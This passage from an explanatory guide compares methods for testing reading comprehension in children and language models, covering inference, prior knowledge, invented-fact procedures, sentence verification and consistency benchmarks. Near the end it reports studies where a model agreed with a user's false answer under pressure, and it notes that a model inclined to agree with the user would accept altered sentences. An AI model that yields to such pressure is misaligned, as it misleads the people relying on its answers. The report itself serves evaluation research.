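Only 56 of the 102 positive results, or 55 per cent, are right. The test rarely misclassifies a child without the deficit, but there are so many of those children that they account for the other 46 positives.

Now suppose every child takes three such tests, and the tester diagnoses a deficit only if at least two are positive. If the tests make their errors independently, the probability of this is

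for a poor comprehender: 3 × 0.70² × 0.30 + 0.70³ = 0.784

for another child: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The tester would identify about 63 poor comprehenders and misdiagnose about 7 other children, so 90 per cent of the diagnoses would be right. The three tests together would also find more poor comprehenders than one test does.

The improvement depends on the errors being independent, which is unlikely if the tests share a format. A child who misreads difficult words may fail three short cloze tests in a row despite understanding spoken language well. Suppose half of each test's false alarms come from a shared cause like this, which makes a child fail all three. The rule would then wrongly diagnose about 25 children instead of 7, and only 72 per cent of the diagnoses would be right. If all the errors were shared, the second and third tests would add nothing, and the figure would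 fall back to 55 per cent.

With language models, the more common worry is a pass the model doesn't deserve. A model may pass three multiple-choice benchmarks because it is good at eliminating options, or three retelling tests scored by the same judge because it writes well. Adding thousands of questions in the same format reduces chance errors but not the errors those questions share. An evaluator would learn more from pairing a short-answer test scored against reference answers with a retelling scored by propositions, because a model is less likely to pass both for the same wrong reason.

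Formats may also give different results because they measure different parts of comprehension. A model that answers every question correctly but leaves the reasons out of its retelling may have found each fact when asked, without connecting the facts into a situation model. Reporting only the majority verdict would hide that difference, so the evaluator should also report the score for each format.

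## Controlling prior knowledge and testing inference

Comprehension scores also depend on what readers already know about the subject. This matters most for questions that require an inference, because the reader has to supply something the text leaves out. A reader who gets such a question wrong may lack the knowledge, or have it but fail to use it.

### Literal questions and inferences

A tester can ask three kinds of question about this passage: "Priya took her new kite to the beach. The toy lay on the sand all afternoon. She went home disappointed."

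| Kind | Question | Answer | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Where did Priya take her kite? | To the beach | One sentence |
| Text-connecting inference | What lay on the sand all afternoon? | The kite | Two sentences, and the realisation that "the toy" is the kite |
| Gap-filling inference | Why did the kite stay on the sand? | There was probably no wind | The passage, and the knowledge that kites need wind |

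In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) classified 192 questions that experts had written for a reading test. Only 9 per cent were gap-filling and 10 per cent text-connecting, while another 32 per cent required working out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to. A reader who failed every gap-filling question could still score 91 per cent, so an evaluator testing inference should report scores for each kind of question separately.

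Ma, Flor and Wang also asked GPT-4o to write new questions of a particular kind. Experts judged 93.8 per cent of them good enough to use, but only 42.6 per cent were of the kind requested. If a model writes the questions for a test of inference, a person should check what each one requires.

Inferences also differ in how much the reader needs them. Barnes, Dennis and Haefele-Kalvaitis (1996), in *The Effects of Knowledge Availability and Knowledge Accessibility on Coherence*, give the example of a family that sets out for a picnic but eats at home. The story makes little sense unless the reader infers a reason, such as rain or a broken-down car. Barnes and colleagues call this a coherence inference. An elaborative inference only adds detail, as when someone reads about a gorgeous sunny day and imagines a blue sky.

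### How knowledge can pass for reading skill

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, used a story about baseball to separate knowledge from reading ability. They gave 624 pupils in seventh and eighth grade a quiz about the game. Teachers read the quiz aloud so that weak readers wouldn't be at a disadvantage. The researchers then chose 64 pupils who scored either above the 70th percentile or below the 30th on the quiz, and likewise on a standard comprehension test. This gave them four groups of 16, one for each combination of high or low knowledge and high or low reading ability.

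Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning, split into five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened, then retold it.

| Group | Ideas retold, out of 197 | Correct moves, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 131.5 | 31.4 |
| Poor readers who knew baseball | 113.8 | 27.5 |
| Good readers who didn't | 68.4 | 18.8 |
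| Poor readers who didn't | 48.4 | 13.9 |

Poor readers who knew baseball retold 66 per cent more than good readers who didn't. On a test of baseball passages, the poor readers would have looked like the better ones.

Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability when they analysed eight measures together, and concluded that knowledge can compensate for poor reading. In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020) object that failing to find an effect doesn't show that none exists. The groups were small, and Recht and Leslie had made the good and poor readers more alike by leaving out poor readers with very low vocabulary scores to avoid problems with word recognition.

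The retelling scores support this objection. Averaging across the groups gives the advantage from each factor:

knowledge: (131.5 + 113.8) / 2 − (68.4 + 48.4) / 2 ≈ 64 ideas

reading ability: (131.5 + 68.4) / 2 − (113.8 + 48.4) / 2 ≈ 19 ideas

The 95 per cent interval for the advantage of good readers, calculated from the variation that Recht and Leslie report, is about 5 to 33 ideas. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn call this difference unreliable, but the interval excludes zero. The result concerns only one of the eight measures, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason not to cite the study as evidence that reading ability makes no difference. The effect of knowledge is much larger and isn't in dispute.

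Asking the questions without the passage would not reveal this problem. Nobody can say what happened in that half inning without reading about it, so the questions would pass the check for passage-independence. Yet pupils who knew baseball retold more than twice as much as those who didn't.

Readers also need the relevant knowledge at the right time. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn describe an experiment by Bransford and Johnson in which people heard a passage that is baffling without its context. Those who saw a picture of the scene beforehand understood and remembered more than those who saw it afterwards or not at all.

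Poor comprehenders may know less than their classmates partly because they learn less from reading. Nation, Cocksey and colleagues (2010), in *A longitudinal investigation of early reading and language skills in children*, followed children from the start of school and identified 15 poor comprehenders at the age of eight. At five, these children had average scores for naming pictures and defining words. From six onwards, they did worse at defining words than children who read as accurately but understood more. This fits the idea that poor comprehension holds back the growth of knowledge, but they were already weak in other areas of language at five, which could also explain why they fell behind in defining words.

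### Teaching every child the same facts

To compare children's inferences fairly, Barnes and colleagues taught them knowledge that none of them could have had before. The procedure has five steps:

1. The examiner reads out 20 facts about an imaginary world called Gan, such as that its turtles have ice skates attached to their feet and its bears have blue fur.
2. For each fact, the child chooses the right picture from four. The examiner corrects any mistakes and repeats those items until the child has got every fact right.
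3. The child hears a story set on Gan, one episode at a time, and answers questions after each episode.
4. The examiner asks about the facts again, to find out which ones the child still remembers.
5. The examiner scores only the inferences that depend on facts the child still remembers.

In one episode, two children, Dack and Tane, put on coats of bear fur and keep falling over on an icy path. They see two turtles, and Dack wishes he were a turtle. A listener has to remember that the turtles have ice skates to make sense of the wish, so connecting the two is a coherence inference. Realising that the coats are blue is an elaborative inference.

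In their first experiment, Barnes and colleagues tested 51 children aged 6 to 15. The six- and seven-year-olds made only 33 per cent of the coherence inferences and 11 per cent of the elaborative ones, compared with 81 and 66 per cent among the oldest children. Differences in knowledge of Gan can't explain this gap, because every age group remembered at least 18 of the 20 facts on average after the story.

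A second experiment, with 96 children, tested whether the youngest couldn't make the inferences or just didn't make them unprompted. The examiner first asked an indirect question, "What did Dack wish?", and later a direct one, "Why did Dack wish he was a turtle?" Among the six- and seven-year-olds, coherence inferences rose from 37 per cent with indirect questions to 71 per cent with direct ones. But the children also had less to remember when they answered the direct questions, which repeated the relevant event and came only minutes after they had recalled the facts.

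Before the story, the researchers also timed each child's recall of each fact. Children were generally about twice as likely to use a fact they could recall quickly as one that took them longer. A reader may therefore be able to state a fact when asked but not think of it in time to understand a sentence.

### Where poor comprehenders go wrong

Cain, Oakhill, Barnes and Bryant (2001) used a shorter version of the procedure with poor comprehenders. They screened 163 children aged seven and eight, then selected 13 poor comprehenders and 13 good ones who read words with equal accuracy. The groups were about two and a half years apart in reading comprehension. The children learned 12 facts and listened to six episodes, so they did not have to decode any text.

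Immediately after the story, both groups remembered almost all the facts, averaging 11.8 and 11.9 out of 12. But the poor comprehenders made 36 per cent of the coherence inferences and 32 per cent of the elaborative ones, while the good comprehenders made 63 and 56 per cent.

Cain and colleagues then looked at why each inference had failed. Multiplying their group averages gives a rough breakdown for the coherence questions:

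| What happened | Poor comprehenders | Good comprehenders |
|---|---|---|
| The child made the inference | 36% | 63% |
| The child didn't recall the relevant event from the story | 23% | 4% |
| The child recalled the event and the fact but didn't combine them | 39% | 32% |
| The child made a different inference | 2% | 1% |

Children in both groups often failed to combine the event with the fact. The main difference was that poor comprehenders much more often failed to recall the relevant event. Cain and colleagues conclude that these children have trouble selecting the information an inference needs. The poor comprehenders also remembered less of the story's literal content, but a difference in inferences remained when the researchers allowed for this.

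When the examiner followed up a failure with a direct question, the poor comprehenders' total for coherence inferences rose to 71 per cent and the good comprehenders' to 97 per cent. The poor comprehenders could therefore make many of the inferences they had initially missed when prompted.

The study was small, with only six questions for each type of inference. The groups remembered the same number of facts after the story, but they may have differed in how firmly they held them. A week later, the good comprehenders remembered 11.9 facts and the poor comprehenders remembered 10.8. Other research supports the broader conclusion that inference depends on more than knowledge. *Developmental differences in children's generation of knowledge-based inferences* cites evidence that inference skill predicts reading comprehension after allowing for intelligence, word reading, vocabulary and relevant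 background knowledge.

### Running the procedure on a language model

An evaluator can use the same procedure with a language model. Suppose the evaluator writes 12 facts about an imaginary country called Velm and a short story to go with each. One item might be:

- **Fact:** On Velm, wool dissolves in rain.
- **Story:** Ilo hung his only sweater outside after breakfast. There was a downpour at noon, and that evening he went out to buy something warm.
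- **Question:** Why did Ilo need to go shopping?
- **Answer:** His sweater had dissolved.

A reader who doesn't know the fact will probably answer that the sweater was wet, so the right answer is good evidence that the reader used the fact.

The evaluator gives the model all 12 facts, followed by one story and its question, and repeats this for each story. To check recall, the evaluator asks about each fact in a separate copy of the conversation, because a reminder just before the story would make the inference easier. Suppose the model recalls 11 of the 12 facts and makes 6 of the 11 matching inferences:

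recall: 11 / 12 = 0.92

inference, when the model recalls the fact: 6 / 11 = 0.55

The evaluator leaves out the inference that depends on the twelfth fact, since the model couldn't be expected to make it. These scores would suggest that the model's main difficulty is using the facts. If the model had recalled only four facts but made all four matching inferences, the difficulty would be retaining or finding the facts instead.

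For each of the five failures, the evaluator can ask further questions, again in separate copies. What happened to the weather? Which fact about Velm matters here? If wool dissolves in rain and Ilo's wool sweater was out in a downpour, what happened to it? The answers help to locate the problem:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model can't report the downpour | It lost track of the event, as poor comprehenders often did |
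| It reports the downpour but chooses the wrong fact | It failed to select the relevant fact |
| It chooses the right fact but still can't explain the shopping trip | It failed to combine the fact with the story |
| It fails at first but answers correctly when given the event and the fact together | It can make the inference but didn't do so unprompted |
| It answers that the sweater was wet | It relied on ordinary knowledge, or didn't accept the invented fact |

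The evaluator should also test the model on every story without the facts. If the model still answers correctly, the story alone reveals the answer, and the evaluator should remove the item.

Twelve items are enough to illustrate the method but not to judge a model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 6 correct answers out of 11 runs from about 28 to 79 per cent. With 600 correct out of 1,100, it would extend only about 3 points either side of 55 per cent.

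As with retelling, the model has the text in its input, so a high recall score shows only that it can find a fact when asked directly. The evaluator can make this harder by putting a long stretch of other text between the facts and the story.

### Preventing shortcuts

A model might find the right fact by matching words. If the question asked what the rain did to Ilo's wool sweater, "wool" and "rain" would match the fact that wool dissolves in rain. The story and question above use "sweater" and "downpour" instead, so the model has to know what those words mean.

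NoLiMa, a benchmark for long texts, follows the same principle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes its 58 pairs of questions and "needles", which are sentences hidden in a lot of irrelevant text. One needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, so this is a gap-filling inference. But because NoLiMa relies on prior knowledge, a wrong answer may mean only that the model doesn't know where the building is, an uncertainty that invented facts remove.

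The evaluator should also include lures, which are facts that resemble the question but don't answer it. One lure might be that shops on Velm give away sweaters on holidays. A model that chooses facts by resemblance would do well only on a test without lures. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that irrelevant passages lower NoLiMa scores more when a search tool picks them for their similarity to the question than when they are picked at random.

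The model also needs to be told that the invented facts are true in the story. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a benchmark of 3,500 items with false rules in subjects such as physics and history. The wording hints that a rule is, say, someone's personal theory, and the model should notice the hint and answer according to reality. A model that has learned to look for such hints might reject the claim that wool dissolves in rain. The evaluator can prevent this by stating that everything in the list is true on Velm.

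A fact that contradicts ordinary knowledge is a harder test than one that is merely new. In a passage where wool dissolves in rain, the model has to override its prior knowledge. A fact about a made-up fruit called a brell creates no such conflict. An evaluator should use both kinds of fact and report the results separately, because a model that fails only when facts contradict its prior knowledge may still be able to make inferences.

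Results for recent models support this separation. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5.2. Not every model was in every experiment. A model had to give an answer and the numbers of the lines that support it. In one NoLiMa item, a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks who can't eat brandade, a dish made with fish. A model could guess "Stuart", but it gets full credit only if it also cites the right line.

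In some tests, Banerjee and colleagues added a second sentence that either stated the missing world knowledge or contradicted it. When an answer rested on both sentences, the models often failed to cite all the evidence. If a model already knew what the second sentence stated, it may have left that sentence out because it didn't need it. More worryingly, the models' use of evidence got much worse when the text contradicted their knowledge. The gap widened between how often they answered correctly and how often they did so with the right evidence, so a score for answers alone would have hidden part of the problem.

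Leading models can now easily combine two facts stated in a short text. Banerjee and colleagues hid pairs of facts in about 10,000 characters of unrelated statements and asked questions that needed both facts. Every leading model they tested gave the right answer with the right evidence at least 98 per cent of the time. Such a model would probably do much better than 6 out of 11 on the Velm stories, and an evaluator would need longer texts or subtler inferences to find its limits.

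### Replacing familiar names with invented ones

An evaluator can take a real text and change the names and numbers instead of inventing a whole world. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) did this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions for each article and then made ten versions of it with invented people, places, dates and quantities. Rules kept each version consistent, so that numbers still added up and events stayed in order.

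They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen3.5. All nine did significantly worse on the invented texts when the questions required reasoning and had answers that changed with the names and numbers. Inference questions contributed most to the decline, which reached 15.7 points for the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

When the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the answer that was right for the original, so they were probably not repeating memorised facts about the real subject. Familiarity seems to help less directly, somewhat as knowledge of baseball helps a reader follow a game.

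Scores also dropped on literal questions, whose answers the text stated outright. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on literal questions and 7.0 on reasoning questions, while OLMo-3-7B-Think lost 9.3 and 8.1. Unfamiliar names made it harder for these two models even to find stated information, so their lower scores on reasoning questions don't show a specific weakness in inference. Evaluators need literal questions about the same texts to tell whether a drop is specific to inference.

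### Following the rules of an invented language

A text about an invented world still uses ordinary English, so a model may be able to rely on familiar word patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by inventing the language as well. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender and colleagues (2021). Zimmerman and colleagues set out to test a strong version of the idea, that surface patterns such as which words often occur together can explain everything language models do.

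The researchers described the rules of several artificial languages in plain English and asked models to use the languages without giving them examples of correct output. The models were GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3, with Qwen3 run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

One task used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, while others presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If models repeated unusual material from the prompt, both requests would produce many rare pairs. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2 per cent in the English stories and 57 per cent in the new language. Only Llama-3 showed no reliable difference between the two requests.

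In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb. When the added verb also had to be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs, even though related words normally appear together in English.

The hardest tasks were translations between invented languages. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it would change the meaning. Qwen3 with step-by-step reasoning sometimes produced a perfect translation. In an even harder version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a match, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

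Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form "meaning-mediated" abstractions, which represent what an instruction requires and not just which words usually go together. For at least some models, this explains the results better than surface patterns alone. All the models beat random strings on the easier translation task, but a model could do that by copying some of the right endings from the prompt, so the perfect translations are stronger evidence.

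The study doesn't show that the models understand what a text describes. A translator can replace a past-tense ending by rule without picturing the event, just as a child can pronounce a word by rule without knowing what it means. Zimmerman and colleagues say their results are not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. To test comprehension, an evaluator could write a story in the invented language, check that the model can translate each sentence, and then ask it questions about the events.

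### Working out whether an event has finished

Readers also infer when things happen. "Lena ran down the stairs" implies that she reached the bottom, but "Lena was running down the stairs" doesn't tell us whether she did. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models draw this distinction, using 16 stories from earlier research with people. It tests GPT-4o and six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 30 versions of each prompt.

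The models had to judge statements such as "Lena downstairs" as true, false, both or impossible to decide.

| Wording in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| Lena was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

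The models did about as well as people on finished events and much worse on unfinished ones, but the expected answers for unfinished events are debatable. The sentence doesn't settle whether Lena got downstairs. She was not there yet while she was running, but she may well have arrived by the end of the story. The 18 per cent figure therefore shows a large difference between models and people, but not necessarily that the models misunderstood the sentence.

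Another experiment avoided this ambiguity by asking about causes. In one story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha then arranged flowers in a vase, and several sentences later there was a loud noise. People more often attribute the noise to the dishes if Rob was still washing them, since a finished task is less likely to cause a later noise. The models showed the same tendency, but most named the unfinished task as the cause less often than people did. Larger models came closer to the human pattern.

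These models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The design also doesn't control for prior knowledge, because a reader's answer depends partly on knowing how long it usually takes to run down stairs or wash dishes. An evaluator could combine the design with the taught-knowledge procedure by stating that bread on Velm takes three days to bake. If Ilo was baking a loaf on Monday morning and guests arrived that evening, a reader who uses the fact should infer that the bread wasn't ready. Changing the baking time to one hour, with the story unchanged, should reverse the answer.

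## Changing the wording, the meaning and the task

A reader who understands a text will change an answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does. In the story about the loaf on Velm, for example, changing the baking time should reverse the answer, but rewording the story should not affect it. An evaluator can build a whole test on these two expectations by altering a text, a question or a task in a controlled way.

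### Four kinds of test sentence

Reading researchers have had a test of this kind since the 1970s. Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979), in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, had children read a passage of 12 sentences and then, without looking back, judge 16 test sentences. The children marked a sentence "old" if it meant the same as a sentence in the passage, whatever its wording, and "new" if it didn't. These examples come from a third-grade text:

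| Kind | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One drift was piled against the garage door. | Old |
| Paraphrase | One mound blocked the entrance to the garage. | Old |
| Meaning change | One drift was piled against the cellar door. | New |
| Distractor | If it kept snowing the schools would be closed next week. | New |

A distractor fits the topic, but the passage doesn't state it.

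Suppose a child remembers the words of the passage but not what they meant. The sentence about the cellar shares seven of its eight words with the original, so the child wrongly accepts it. The paraphrase shares only "one", "the" and "garage", so the child wrongly rejects it. With four sentences of each kind, this child gets half the answers right, as do two other readers who go wrong in different ways:

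| Reader | Originals | Paraphrases | Meaning changes | Distractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the passage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Only matches words | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Accepts anything that fits the topic | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Guesses (on average) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The total can't tell the last three readers apart, but the scores for each kind of sentence can.

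Later versions make word matching easier to spot. In *Psychometric validation of the Sentence Verification Technique to assess L2 reading comprehension*, Pichette, Béland and colleagues (2014) used two originals, five paraphrases, five meaning changes and four distractors for each text. They chose this mix because most people easily recognise originals and distractors. A pure word matcher would get 6 of the 16 right, or 38 per cent. In *The Usage of Meaning Identification Technique in Measuring Reading Comprehension Skills*, Esmer and Güneş (2019) tried a variant with only paraphrases and meaning changes, on which a word matcher would get nothing right.

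Readers also differ in how readily they say "old". To allow for this, Royer and colleagues calculated a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(share of old sentences accepted) − z(share of new sentences accepted)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who accepts 84 per cent of the old sentences and 16 per cent of the new ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. A more cautious reader who accepts 69 per cent of the old and 7 per cent of the new has a d′ of 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. Their d′ is the same, although the first reader gets 84 per cent of the answers right and the second gets 81. The word matcher accepts half of the old sentences and half of the new ones, so its d′ is 0.

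### Does the technique measure comprehension?

Royer and colleagues first tested 54 fifth- and sixth-graders on texts about two grades below, at, and two grades above their class's reading level. Scores fell as the texts became harder, from 83 to 70 per cent among the fifth-graders and from 79 to 68 per cent among the sixth-graders. Scores on a comprehension test should fall in this way, but so would scores on a test of decoding or memory.

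The scores for each kind of sentence are more informative. These are for texts at the children's own level:

| Grade | Originals | Paraphrases | Meaning changes | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 89% | 54% | 73% | 90% |
| Sixth | 86% | 62% | 52% | 86% |

The sixth-graders were right on 57 per cent of the paraphrases and meaning changes combined, not far above guessing. Their overall score of 71 per cent came mostly from sentences that a word matcher would also get right. But they may not have been poor comprehenders. They couldn't look back at the text, so a child who had pictured the snowdrift correctly might still have forgotten whether it lay against the garage or the cellar.

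The children's scores correlated at 0.73 with the reading section of a standard achievement test. In a second experiment, with 42 children and a different achievement test, the correlation was 0.49. General ability correlated more strongly with the standard reading section (0.79) than with sentence verification (0.53). Royer and colleagues suggest that their technique depends less on reasoning, because it tests only what the passage states. This is only a possible explanation, since a less reliable test would also correlate less with everything else. They also warn that their samples were too small for stable correlations.

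The second experiment also compared two grades on the same fourth-grade texts. Fourth- and sixth-graders both got 84 per cent right, but the average d′ was 1.38 for the younger children and 2.50 for the older ones. Royer and colleagues take this as a sign that d′ detects differences that percentages miss. The figures are hard to reconcile, though, because a child who gets 84 per cent right on equal numbers of old and new sentences should have a d′ of about 2 or more.

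Later evidence is stronger. Pichette and colleagues gave four texts to 171 French-speaking adults who were learning English and found a reliability of 0.82. In a companion study, people who answered without having read the texts scored at chance, so the test avoids the fault that Keenan and Betjemann found in the Gray test. Esmer and Güneş piloted the version with only paraphrases and meaning changes with 26 pupils. They report reliabilities of 0.72 and 0.78 on two Turkish texts, about the same as for the full version.

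The technique's main limit is that it tests the textbase but not the situation model. Someone who reads that heart valves open in one direction could accept every paraphrase, reject every meaning change and still be unable to say what happens when a valve leaks. Testing the situation model requires questions that need an inference.

### Giving the sentences to a language model

An evaluator can give a model the passage with one test sentence at a time, in separate copies of the conversation, and ask whether the sentence matches the passage in meaning. The model still has the passage when it answers, so forgetting can't explain its errors as it can a child's. A good score therefore shows that the model can compare meanings, but doesn't show that it can remember them.

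Suppose a model gets 98 per cent of originals right, 95 per cent of paraphrases, 70 per cent of meaning changes and 97 per cent of distractors. It accepts 30 per cent of the sentences in which a small change has made the statement false, even though its average score is 90 per cent. A model that tends to agree with the user would show this pattern too. The evaluator can check for this by reversing the question and asking whether the sentence differs from the passage.

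A simple program that counts the words each test sentence shares with the passage gives a useful baseline. If it correctly rejects a meaning change or accepts a paraphrase, that item can't separate understanding from word matching, and the evaluator should rewrite it. The evaluator should also run the test without the passage, even if people score at chance that way. One of the items that adults found hardest in a study by Pichette and colleagues was about a frog without lungs. The altered sentence said that the lack of lungs helps the frog float. Air-filled lungs help animals float, so a model that knows some biology could reject the sentence without reading the text.

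### From altered questions to repeated ones

Researchers who test models arrived at similar methods. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a benchmark question, usually ones that change the right answer. A model counts as consistent only if it answers every version correctly. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced *GSM-Symbolic*, which changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems but not the way to solve them. The models they tested are long out of date, but the testing method is still in use.

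Another check is to ask the same question again. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models and 400 people questions about short texts with common words. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Each model answered every question three times, both in one word and with no length limit.

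GPT-4 was right 83 per cent of the time, and Llama 2 and Falcon 66 per cent. The other four models did no better than chance. The models also often changed their answers when a question was repeated. Falcon, the most consistent model, gave the same answer all three times to only 83 per cent of the questions. People were more accurate and more consistent, and unlike the models they did equally well in both answer formats.

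Consistent answers are not enough to show understanding. Gemini gave three matching answers 80 per cent of the time, but these were often wrong, and a reader who only matches words would be perfectly consistent. Some expected answers were also debatable. One question was whether Molly was kissed if Donna was kissed by Molly. The expected answer is no, though Dentella and colleagues accept that some people think of kissing as mutual. They also argue that even GPT-4 falls short of the best people, because 51 participants made no errors, but by that standard most people fall short too, since the other 349 made at least one error.

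### Humanity's First Exam

Current models do far better on simple questions, but they still aren't fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with both repeated and altered questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill and reasoning but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The tasks include editing a string of letters, following a chain of deductions and counting objects in an image.

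Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would be right on four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 tries in all. If it got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all right is

(number of ways to pick 4 from *c*) / (number of ways to pick 4 from 6)

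If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83 per cent. The chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is only 33 per cent, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no wrong answer. A family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 100 to 33 per cent.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
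|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries and averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Some drop was inevitable. If a model were right 96.9 per cent of the time, the average for those five, and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 tries right about 60 per cent of the time:

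0.969¹⁶ ≈ 0.60

The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any errors had them on only one of the four questions. A model that lacked a skill would tend to fail the whole family, so these models mostly seem to have the skill but fail in particular circumstances.

It is less clear what those circumstances are. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. It may have been harder in a way its writers hadn't noticed, even though they had checked that its logic matched that of the others.

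The failures most like accepting a meaning change come from altered versions of well-known puzzles. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar puzzle and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1 per cent of all answers in the study, although most questions gave no opportunity for this mistake. A language model labelled the causes and a second one agreed on 84 per cent of the cases, but people only spot-checked the labels.

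The exam is limited as evidence about reading because visual errors, such as miscounting objects, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 tries right 83 to 97 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on everyday tasks. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, which makes it less likely that the writers had exploited those models' weaknesses.

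The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People tried only one question from each family, once each, and got 90.8 per cent right. If their errors fell at random, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human errors probably cluster too, so the true figure would be higher, but nobody measured it.

### Facts that a model gives in one conversation and not in another

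A model may also know a fact but fail to give it because of what came earlier in the conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, selected facts that a model gave correctly in answer to two different wordings of a question. They then insisted on a false answer until the model accepted it, and asked again.

The small model Llama 3.2 3B recovered the right answer in only 16 of 46 cases. It was right in 42 when a neutral exchange replaced the argument and the final question stayed the same. The model could evidently still produce most of the facts, but the preceding conversation stopped it from doing so. The other models in that experiment showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

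The wording of the final question mattered less, if at all. With the argument still in the conversation, Llama was right 24 times out of 47 with one wording and 29 times with another, a difference that chance could easily explain. The wording of the pressure, however, substantially affected how often models gave in. One wrong answer in a long conversation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. An evaluator should ask again in a new conversation, using more than one wording.

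### Explaining a concept and using it

An evaluator can also keep the content the same and change the task, for example by asking a model to explain a concept and then to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models often explained a concept correctly but failed to use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, sham settlements built to look real from the front.

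Their argument begins with why short exams work for people. Someone who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake whether defining a haiku, recognising one or writing one. Because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways, one good question can reveal the mistake. A language model might combine right and wrong answers in a way that no person would:

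| | Syllables in the second line? | Is this 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Pattern of the poem it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | 7 | Yes | 5-7-5 |
| Person with a misconception | 8 | No | 5-8-5 |
| Model with potemkin understanding | 7 | Yes | 5-8-5 |

For these two people, the first question is enough to tell who understands. For the model it isn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that no person with a misconception could answer entirely correctly. In symbols, if *f* is an interpretation that a person could hold, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every question *x* in the keystone, then *f* = *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly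 but its interpretation isn't *f*\*.

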